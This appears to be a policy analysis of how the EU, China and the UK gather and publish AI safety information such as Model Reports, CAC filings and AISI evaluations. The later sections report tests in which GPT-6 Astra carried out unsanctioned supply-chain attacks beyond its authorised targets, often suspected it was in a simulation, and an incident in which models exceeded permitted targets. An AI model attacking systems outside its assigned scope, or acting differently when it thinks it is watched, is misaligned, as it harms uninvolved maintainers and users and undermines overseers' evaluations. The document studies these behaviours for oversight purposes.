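The Model Report resembles the full account of method, one of the four forms listed earlier, with a few of the 2,000 transcripts added. The company writes almost all of it. Small and mid-sized companies may include less detail to suit their capacity.

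### When the report arrives

Measure 7.7 requires a signatory to give the AI Office access to the report, in nearly all cases without redactions, by the time it places the model on the market. The chapter does not require the company to wait for the AI Office to read the report or approve the release, so people would usually already be using the model by the time an official found a serious flaw.

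A company may also delay the report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must then send an interim report without delay, explaining why it accepts the risks and giving any information about wider changes in risk, but this need not include the evaluation results. If a company released a model on Monday 1 March 2027, the AI Office could receive its explanation that day but not the full evidence until Monday 22 March. If the model were open-weight, an objection based on that evidence would come too late to stop the weights becoming public.

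The AI Office receives a signatory's framework before the Model Report. The signatory must finalise the framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. The framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. The AI Office should therefore know roughly what the company considers dangerous and how soon it expects to develop such a model.

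After release, the company must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. A serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable could provide such grounds. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. For other updates it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the chapter doesn't define. The AI Office normally gets access within five business days of the company approving the update, but the same 15-day delay is available.

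For their most capable models, companies must also provide an updated report at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is what the code calls a "similarly safe or safer model". Such a model scores no higher than an accepted reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and poses no materially different danger. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify.

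A company would not have to file a Model Report for a model it uses only internally, because the duty applies only to models placed on the market. California's duty to file internal-use summaries is stronger here, at least on paper, because it doesn't depend on release. The AI Office may still learn about an internal model from the six-month plans or an incident report. Four members of the European Parliament argued that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. The Commission replied that it can enforce the AI Act from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. That would cover a model that escaped and attacked European companies, but perhaps not a dangerous model that stayed on its developer's servers.

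### The public's share

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards.

It is hard to know when publication is "necessary". A company could argue that it almost never is, because the AI Office has the full report and can assess the risk itself. Critics could reply that outside specialists notice errors that the company and the AI Office both miss, so publication is almost always necessary. The code's recitals support the critics to some extent, since under them every measure is to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But the drafters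 wouldn't have written "if and insofar as" if they had wanted every company to publish every time. The case for publishing seems strongest when people outside the company need to act, such as hospitals that need to prepare for a model that is much better at cyberattacks. No independent body decides in advance, so the company makes the first judgement and the AI Office can object later.

Even if the developer in the example accepted that it had to publish, the two audiences would receive very different documents.

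| Part of the biology example | What the AI Office should receive | What the public summary would probably have to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 12, 41 and 57 | All three, with the scoring and elicitation methods | A high-level description of the result, perhaps without a score |
| The model's answers | At least five random samples, and more on request | Nothing |
| The filter and restricted servers | A description of each safeguard and the filter's limitations | A high-level description |
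| The university laboratory's report | The report, unless confidentiality obligations prevent it | Nothing |
| The decision to release | A detailed justification and the conditions under which it would fail | Nothing beyond the level of risk found |
| The next six months | Planned techniques and expected changes in capabilities | Nothing |

A company does not have to publish a Model Report if the model is similarly safe or safer, or a framework if all its models are. This makes some sense, as few people would benefit from a new document about every small variant, but it depends on the company having compared the models properly.

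Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks, which the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared with the code's measures. The code probably didn't prompt all of these frameworks. OpenAI's version dates from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, before the final code appeared in July, and Meta refused to sign the code.

Published summaries of Model Reports are harder to identify. Measure 10.2 doesn't prescribe a title or a place to register them, and the Commission's page lists signatories but no summaries. A system card that covers risk results and safeguards could probably serve as a summary. But unless the company labels it as one, readers can't tell whether it is a summary of the Model Report or a card the company would have published anyway. They also can't tell what the full report contained.

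California's law reduces the practical importance of all this, because people in the EU can also read the transparency reports it requires. But the EU's code covers some risks that California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. Samwald and colleagues name harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks. If a company tested whether its model could sway large numbers of voters, the result would belong in the Model Report, but California wouldn't require the company to publish it. Measure 10.2 may be the only rule in the five jurisdictions that could make such a result public.

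### How the EU protects the file

The chapter's recitals provide that the AI Office will handle the information it receives according to Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission and others involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain. The article specifically protects trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with non-EU regulators that have agreed to suitable confidentiality arrangements.

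Article 78 restricts officials, not developers, so a developer could put its whole Model Report online. Measure 7.7 lists a publicly accessible link as one way to deliver the report.

Article 78 also doesn't fully exempt documents from public requests. Regulation 1049/2001, which sets the EU's access-to-documents rules, lets citizens and residents request documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only part of a document needs protection, the Commission should release the rest.

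Unlike a journalist in California, a European journalist who asked for a Model Report would therefore have a chance, though probably a small one, of getting at least some pages. EU courts have let the Commission presume that whole categories of documents, such as those in merger and state aid files, are confidential without examining each page. They might allow the same for AI files. But in 2020 the Court of Justice upheld decisions by the European Medicines Agency to release study reports that drug companies had submitted. A Model Report is arguably closer to a drug study than to a merger file, since its main subject is whether a product is safe. But it also contains company plans and security details, which the Commission would have good reasons to withhold.

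### What the AI Office has asked for since August 2026

Before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office relied mainly on cooperation, which did produce information. According to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about hacking incidents involving their models before the public knew.

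The Commission can now demand information under Article 91 of the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can require documentation and any additional information needed to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. These powers apply to both signatories and non-signatories. Signatories have also agreed to have detailed descriptions of their models, evaluations and safeguards ready for the AI Office, and to keep them for at least ten years after release.

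The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked companies how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients at that point. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported her later statement that the safety requests had gone to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and that the companies questioned included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. About 20 companies received requests on copyright and training data. The Commission also sent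 guidance on how external evaluation should work.

These requests may not have been fully binding, although lawyers and journalists have described them that way. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, as opposed to models, Mondaq distinguishes a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, from a request by formal decision. Euractiv reported that companies are legally required to answer the Commission's formal requests about models, but risk a fine for not responding only after a second request. So a company that received a request in August could probably have ignored the first letter without being fined immediately, though this would have been unwise if it wanted the regulator's goodwill.

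A proper Model Report should already describe security measures and evaluators' access, so it is striking that the AI Office had to ask about them. Some recipients, such as the Chinese companies, are not listed signatories and so had not committed to filing one. For the others, perhaps the reports were too thin, or the AI Office wanted answers for which it could hold the companies legally responsible. Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had judged documents voluntarily disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic to be insufficient, according to a blog summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It isn't clear whether those documents included Model Reports. If they did, that would be evidence that a detailed list of required contents isn't enough to produce a detailed report.

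Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the AI Office knew about a security incident at OpenAI called "RubyGems" and was in informal contact with the company, but that OpenAI had not submitted an official incident report. Whether OpenAI had to submit one depends on how serious the incident was.

The public knows the topics of the August questions but not how any company answered them. The New Indian Express reported in October that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the rules had already forced providers to give regulators information, but that he declined to give details.

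Testing models directly has also been difficult. The New Indian Express reported that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders, and that an EU official admitted it could happen again. A legal right to evaluate a model is less useful if another government can stop the company from providing it.

The AI Office also has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff in July. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, while The New Indian Express later put the total at about 125. This staff is probably large enough to read the Model Reports of about 10 leading companies closely, but it looks small for a team that must also request more transcripts, follow up on incidents and run its own tests. Brando Benifei, who led the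 European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told AFP that the office needs more resources and technical staff to enforce the law decisively.

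## What do China's filing records contain, and what is made public?

China requires a company to satisfy officials before it offers a chatbot to the public, whereas the EU allows a model's release before the AI Office has read its Model Report. The company gives Chinese officials its test questions, its blocked keywords and the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, but the public sees almost none of this. The official tests mostly check whether a model produces forbidden content, so the developer in the biology example could pass them without anyone in government learning about the score of 57.

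### From assessment to filing number

The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any generative AI service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Chinese rules don't define this phrase, but in practice it covers every public-facing AI service, including foreign ones, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026). Companies that only supply the technology behind such a service must also file, under a separate rule on synthetic content that Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) describe in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

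Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without filing anything under these rules, whereas a large developer in California would have to summarise any assessment it made of the risks.

Pi and colleagues describe two overlapping procedures. An algorithm filing concerns what a service does to its users, and the company completes it online through a CAC portal. A large-model filing concerns the model itself and involves much closer review. It goes roughly like this:

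1. The company assesses its service against official safety requirements or hires a third party to do so. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from a national standards committee, calls for a separate result for each provision: "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable".
2. The company submits the assessment report with its supporting documents and deals with the local CAC office.
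3. The office consults the company and tests the model, often over several rounds.
4. If the review succeeds, the company receives a filing number and CAC adds the service to its national list.

Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the in-person part of this process, so it is hard to tell from the rules which judgements the local office makes and which the national office makes. The division is clearer for companies that build an app on someone else's filed model, because they only need to register the app with the local office.

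A company that skips the filing process can't lawfully launch its service, and some app stores ask for the filing number before they list an app. Officials can also order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. After filing, a company has ten working days to report any change to the information it filed.

The number of filings is growing quickly. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing and local offices had registered 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records 48 services that CAC added in January and February, and its next notice records 72 more for March and April. That brings the total of national filings to 868 if no company has withdrawn.

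The Interim Measures still govern filing in 2026, but China has added related rules. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that rules on human-like AI companions took effect in July, that seven AI services running on phones completed filing that month, and that China's planning agency wants to speed up work on a general AI law. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, *Boiling the Frog* (2026) describes plans for filing, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors. It also quotes the revised Cybersecurity Law, which directs the state to strengthen the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. That wording could support tests of dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't require them.

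### What the assessment file contains

The file includes ordinary paperwork, such as a business licence and proof that the person responsible for the algorithm works for the company. The technical part describes the model's architecture, data sources and measures against risks. For a large model, the company also submits its user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and set of test questions.

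The current benchmark for the tests is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks. Under the standard, a company should have at least 2,000 test questions covering all of these risks and update the questions every month. It should also have at least 10,000 entries in its keyword list and update the list every week.

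Before collecting training data, the company samples each source, such as a website, and must not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters the data it has collected. The table gives the standard's main sampling rules and pass marks for the filtered data and the finished model.

| What is checked | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
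| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | It refuses at most 5% |

The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. A general model should answer questions on subjects including China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so it has to give acceptable answers about them.

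The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. This is stricter than testing only the finished product, because a company can't pass by putting a good filter on a bad model. But the tested model still has any refusal training it was given, unlike the version that scored 41 and 57 in the biology example.

The pass mark is also an average over all 31 risks, and the standard sets no separate mark for each one. For some risks, the standard requires only 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten on each. A model could answer all ten unsafely and lose only one percentage point, although an official who saw this in the results could presumably object.

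The standard is formally only recommended, and most of its sampling rules are in an appendix marked "for reference", although the 5% limit and the 90% pass mark are in the main text. Pi and colleagues nevertheless call it a "de facto compliance benchmark" for large models. Companies that want a filing number have little reason to argue that it is optional.

The companies that take these tests also helped write them. The standard's drafting organisations include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies' involvement probably made the requirements more practical, but it gave them a chance to argue for tests they could pass.

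### Content control and dangerous capabilities

Of the 31 risks, eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism, and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The other 14 are five commercial violations, seven violations of people's rights and two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful answer. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 test questions and each of the other 14 needs at least 20, so the first two groups account for 850 of the 1,130 questions that the standard assigns to particular risks. The company can divide the remaining questions as it likes.

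None of the 31 is a model's ability to help build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape human control. Instructions for building a weapon would probably still count as unsafe, because the list includes endangering national security and a general category for content that other laws prohibit. But the test checks whether an answer contains something forbidden, not whether the model gives amateurs an ability they would otherwise lack.

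A correct answer to one of the questions about routine laboratory work in the biology example contains nothing that the standard forbids, so the model that scored 57 would pass the Chinese content test on every question. Refusing to answer might even count against it, since the standard requires a model to answer everything that isn't obviously extreme or an attempt to obtain illegal content.

TC260's 2024 document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk that AI could write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these risks, and the 2025 standard developed from it omits the passage. There may be a harmless explanation, such as a plan to cover the risks in another document. But a company that follows the current standard has less official reason to examine them than it had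 in 2024.

Zou's *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* finds that China's rules focus particularly on the safety and security of information content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) concludes that the measures mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophic risk, but that they are important precedents. Calling them precedents seems fair, because Chinese officials can already test a model before its release and could add a biology test without a new law.

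### What the public can see

CAC publishes the algorithm register in batches, as Word documents. The register has no search page, so readers have to download the files and look through them to find a company. Each entry has six fields: algorithm name, category, company, application, main purpose and filing number.

DeepSeek, for example, had two entries by November 2025. The first appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before the company launched the model that made it famous. The table compares the six fields in a public entry with the information a company gives officials when it files a large model.

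| Subject | What officials receive | What the register shows |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Licence, identity documents, proof of employment and a signed commitment | The company's name |
| The algorithm | Architecture, data sources, logic and risk measures | Its name and category |
| The product | Functions, ways to reach them, monthly active users and protections for young people | The application's name and main purpose |
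| The tests | Questions, blocked keywords, labelling rules and the company's assessment | Nothing |
| The outcome | Whatever the consultations and official tests revealed | A filing number |

Someone who found DeepSeek's entry in June 2024 could have learned that the company was preparing a product, but not how capable the model was or how it had performed in any test.

Researchers can use the register as a whole to follow the growth of the Chinese industry, but not to judge the safety of any product in it. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations in November 2025. About 88% of the entries concerned generative AI. Tencent had the most entries, with 33, while three quarters of the organisations had registered only one algorithm.

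Under the standard, companies must also tell users who the service is suitable for, what its limitations are, what personal information it collects and, in summary, which models and algorithms it uses. They can do this on their website or in their user agreement. Neither the standard nor the Interim Measures require them to publish test results.

### What developers and institutes publish by choice

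Chinese developers can publish more than the rules require. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compared technical reports from both countries. The reports on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini mentioned adversarial testing for dangerous capabilities. Reports from the Chinese developer Baichuan covered general capabilities and alignment, meaning how well a model follows its developer's intentions, but not dangerous capabilities. The closest Chinese equivalent to this testing the study found was a safety benchmark from CAICT, a government research institute, which at first treated hazardous chemicals as a form of "content security".

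This comparison uses GPT-4, from 2023, and Claude 3, from early 2024, so it shows how the first generation of large models differed but is weak evidence of what Chinese developers disclose in 2026.

Chinese institutes have since published more. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. The laboratory also published tests of Chinese and foreign models that covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. These publications are much closer to what California expects in a transparency report than anything in the CAC register. But a laboratory that tests other companies' released models can't report what those companies found before release, or whether those findings changed their plans.

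### Reasons for the design, and objections to it

The Interim Measures give equal weight to development and security. Under Article 19, a company must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request, and officials and assessors must keep confidential any commercial secrets they learn. A company can therefore give the state its keyword list without revealing it to competitors. Keeping the list secret also helps the test work, since anyone who had it could avoid the listed words.

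Chinese scholars also defend the system as a way for regulators to learn. In *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, Jia acknowledges that the 2024 document was not binding but still considers it a key step, because a national body had for the first time set out what an AI safety assessment should cover, and regulators could improve the requirements with experience. The history of filing partly supports him, since CAC built the system for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and extended it to generative AI a year later.

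Filing also supports industrial policy. Shenzhen has offered companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register, according to Pi and colleagues. The city may therefore not want its local office to reject many filings, although there is no public evidence that this has affected any decision.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that the duties serve the state's control of content and leave individuals with little recourse. For example, a user can complain if a chatbot refuses to answer a lawful question, but can't see the keyword list that may have caused the refusal.

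Another objection is that outsiders cannot tell how well the review works. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify what companies submit, or whether the officials have enough skilled staff. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so fast. The register lists only successful filings, so the public doesn't know how many companies failed, how many had to change their models before they passed, or how close any service came to the 90% limit.

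The same secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials test for dangerous capabilities. The published standard contains no test for them, but local offices run their own tests during the consultations, and other parts of the government might examine leading models separately. Neither the register nor the standard would show whether officials had asked DeepSeek about biological weapons.

In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, a postgraduate law student's article on the original filing rules for recommendation algorithms, Liu (2025) argues that the legal nature of filing is disputed, that the required contents are unclear and that there is no proper mechanism for making information public. Liu wants to keep the system and add such a mechanism. CAC could partly do this by publishing each service's pass rates, which would not reveal the test questions or the blocked keywords.

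## What do voluntary arrangements with the UK AI Security Institute bring into the open?

UK AISI sometimes publishes test results that China's regulator doesn't, such as how often a named model completed a dangerous task. But it has less power than any of the regulators described so far. It can't demand access to a model, delay a release or fine a company, so it can test a model before release only if the developer agrees.

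### How the institute gets access

The government launched the institute in November 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes it as a secondary check and "not a regulator". The institute chooses models by their estimated risk, with the computing power used in training as one guide, and leaves release decisions to developers.

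Once a model is publicly available, UK AISI can test it much as any customer could, but before release it needs the developer's help. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute asks for a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, the ability to train the model further, the developer's own test results and regular talks with its staff. The institute's quickest tests take one to two weeks including the report, while the deepest take several weeks. A developer that offered access ten days before launch would therefore rule out the deepest tests, even if it never refused access.

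In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. OpenAI says it met the institute roughly weekly between May and August 2025 and received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports at those meetings. OpenAI fixed some of the vulnerabilities by changing its products and others by retraining the classifiers that detect misuse.

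A company can refuse access under a voluntary arrangement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned the voluntary approach on these grounds in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Legal powers don't guarantee access either. The EU faced a long wait to test Anthropic's Mythos, while UK AISI published its own results for the model in April 2026.

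### Confidentiality, and who decides what to publish

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions a possible new programme for sharing technical information with the institute, but contains nothing on confidentiality. The memorandum is voluntary, not legally binding, and "without prejudice to any binding agreements". It therefore allows separate confidentiality contracts, which a company would presumably want before handing over an unreleased model.

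The institute has been more open about its own precautions. It divides its staff into groups with named members and gives each group only the information it needs. It uses one code name for each main AI company and another for each round of testing before a release. It keeps its detailed methods confidential, including from the companies, because a developer that knew them could prepare its model for the test. It also seeks guarantees that companies won't log the questions it puts to their models.

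UK AISI controls the content of its own publications, and the developer controls the system card. In 2024 the institute aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. What it publishes therefore depends heavily on who decides which results are proprietary. Even without a formal veto, a developer has some influence over publication, because it could respond to an unwelcome report by withholding its next model. There is no public evidence that any company has done this to UK AISI.

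The institute drafts its reports before it starts testing, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make. This should make it harder for anyone to skew the conclusions afterwards, although outsiders can't check this unless they see the draft.

At first, UK AISI published only a small part of its work. By its first anniversary in November 2024 it had evaluated 16 models, according to UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, while its paper on early lessons mentioned published results for four. It has published much more since then, but readers still can't tell how many evaluations it has kept private. Other audiences see more, as a UK government factsheet lists AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts as regular recipients of the institute's findings.

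### The promise made in Seoul

Britain's closest thing to a disclosure rule is a set of promises that companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page of the same name (2024).

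The companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Under paragraph VII they also promised "public transparency" about how they assess risks, set thresholds and apply safeguards. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The second exception is narrower than an ordinary trade-secret exception because a company is supposed to weigh its secret against the public's interest in knowing, though the company itself makes that judgment. The developer in the biology example could easily use the first exception to justify withholding its 100 questions, but it would have more trouble justifying withholding the score of 57.

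Companies "should still share" the fuller details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". The commitments define a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. None of the original 16 companies is headquartered in Britain, so the commitments call for sharing the details with UK AISI only if a company chooses to treat it as a trusted actor.

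Signatories have kept their promise to publish a framework better than their promise to be transparent about each model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published frameworks. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published one some weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments, while Google maintained that it was keeping its public promises. McCaslin and colleagues reported that the system cards companies published that year often lacked basic details about methods.

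The commitments don't name anyone to check compliance, and outsiders can rarely see whether a company has given a government fuller details. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to publish frameworks and summaries, so the leading American companies' compliance with the commitments since then is weak evidence that voluntary promises work.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the institute tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

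UK AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. But its performance was still improving when it reached the computing limit the institute had set, so 3 in 10 may be an underestimate.

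This goes well beyond California's requirement that a company summarise the "extent" of an outside evaluator's involvement. A reader learns the number of attempts, the comparison with other models and the main weaknesses of the test. But the institute didn't say when it had received the model, whether Anthropic's safeguards were on, or whether Anthropic had seen the text before publication, and it didn't discuss Anthropic's decision about whom to give the model to. Readers have to rely on Anthropic's system card for the safeguards and the reasons behind the release, and there the company is judging its own product.

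### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave noticeably different impressions of the same model, GPT-6 Astra. Before its release, UK AISI tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of a task. It gave the model cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and watched whether the model attacked software projects unrelated to the exercise. Slipping malicious code into such a project is called a supply-chain attack, and it can reach everyone who uses the project.

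| Published by | Date in 2026 | What it told readers about Astra keeping to its task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, launch announcement | 3 September | Astra went beyond the authorised target 0% of the time, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor |
| OpenAI, overview of the system card | 3 September | Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope |
| OpenAI, the card's account of UK AISI's tests | 3 September | Astra attempted out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when testers expressly prohibited internet access |
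| UK AISI, its own report | 28 September | Astra completed such attacks in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol |

The overview comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes the card's account of the institute's tests and notes that the launch announcement left out independent findings of this kind. So OpenAI published an unfavourable result on the day of release, but someone who read only the announcement or the overview would have concluded that Astra was simply better behaved than Sol.

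UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published 25 days later with a 32-page report, ranked the two models in the opposite order. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that an older model, GPT-5.5, never completed an attack, though the institute ran fewer tests on it.

Both rankings could be right. OpenAI's evidence included a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The institute chose difficult exercises in which earlier attempts had failed, and a model that rarely misbehaves in ordinary work might still do so when it gets stuck. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to clarify how its tests related to Astra's training, and to stress that observing no failures doesn't show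 that a model is reliable everywhere.

The 12% in the card and the 29.2% in the later report probably come from different sets of exercises, since the institute continued its experiments after the first round. The rise therefore doesn't show that Astra got worse. Clear instructions also made a large difference. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the ten exercises most likely to provoke an attack, Astra completed attacks in 26 of 50 runs, but in only 4 of 49 when it was told plainly that anything unlisted was off limits.

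The main weakness of the tests is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and might behave differently if it believed the targets were real. UK AISI acknowledged this but still thought the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. As a reason for caution, Gooding reports that other models have mistaken a real environment for a simulation and then taken unauthorised actions in it.

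### Later tests, and an incident at the institute

On 1 December, UK AISI published results from its hardest simulated network so far. The Cyber and Autonomous Systems team's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models' safeguards were again off.

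Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the results to urge organisations to improve their defences, for example by fixing vulnerabilities within hours and taking old systems offline. This advice is more useful to a hospital's IT department than a percentage in a system card. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, who warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

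The institute has also published a report on an incident in its own testing. On 3 August 2026 it told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted targets during a routine evaluation. OpenAI later disclosed that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved models from another laboratory, which it did not name. No British law specific to AI required the institute or OpenAI to report this.

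### What freedom-of-information law could reach

Anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act 2000 to request information that UK AISI hasn't published. The Act covers the institute because it is part of a government department. It doesn't cover private companies, so it can't be used to obtain a test result that only OpenAI holds.

Suppose the developer in the biology example gave UK AISI its internal results in confidence, and the institute then ran the test itself and got a score of 63. The Act exempts information that an authority obtained from someone else if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. This exemption would probably protect the developer's documents, but it would be harder to apply to the score of 63, because the institute produced it. The government could still refuse to release the score on grounds of national security or commercial interests, but it would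 have to weigh the harm against the public interest in disclosure. It can also withhold unfinished research that it intends to publish, subject to the same weighing.

Information from or about GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, is exempt from disclosure without any weighing of the public interest. This could cover much of the institute's work on cyberattacks.

A journalist would probably be more likely to succeed by asking for a list of the models tested, the dates on which the institute received them, or a redacted access agreement. The journalist can take a refusal to the information regulator and then to a tribunal. This is slow, but the journalist has a better chance than in California, where the public-records exemption covers confidential filings as a class.

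### The American agreements and the missing British bill

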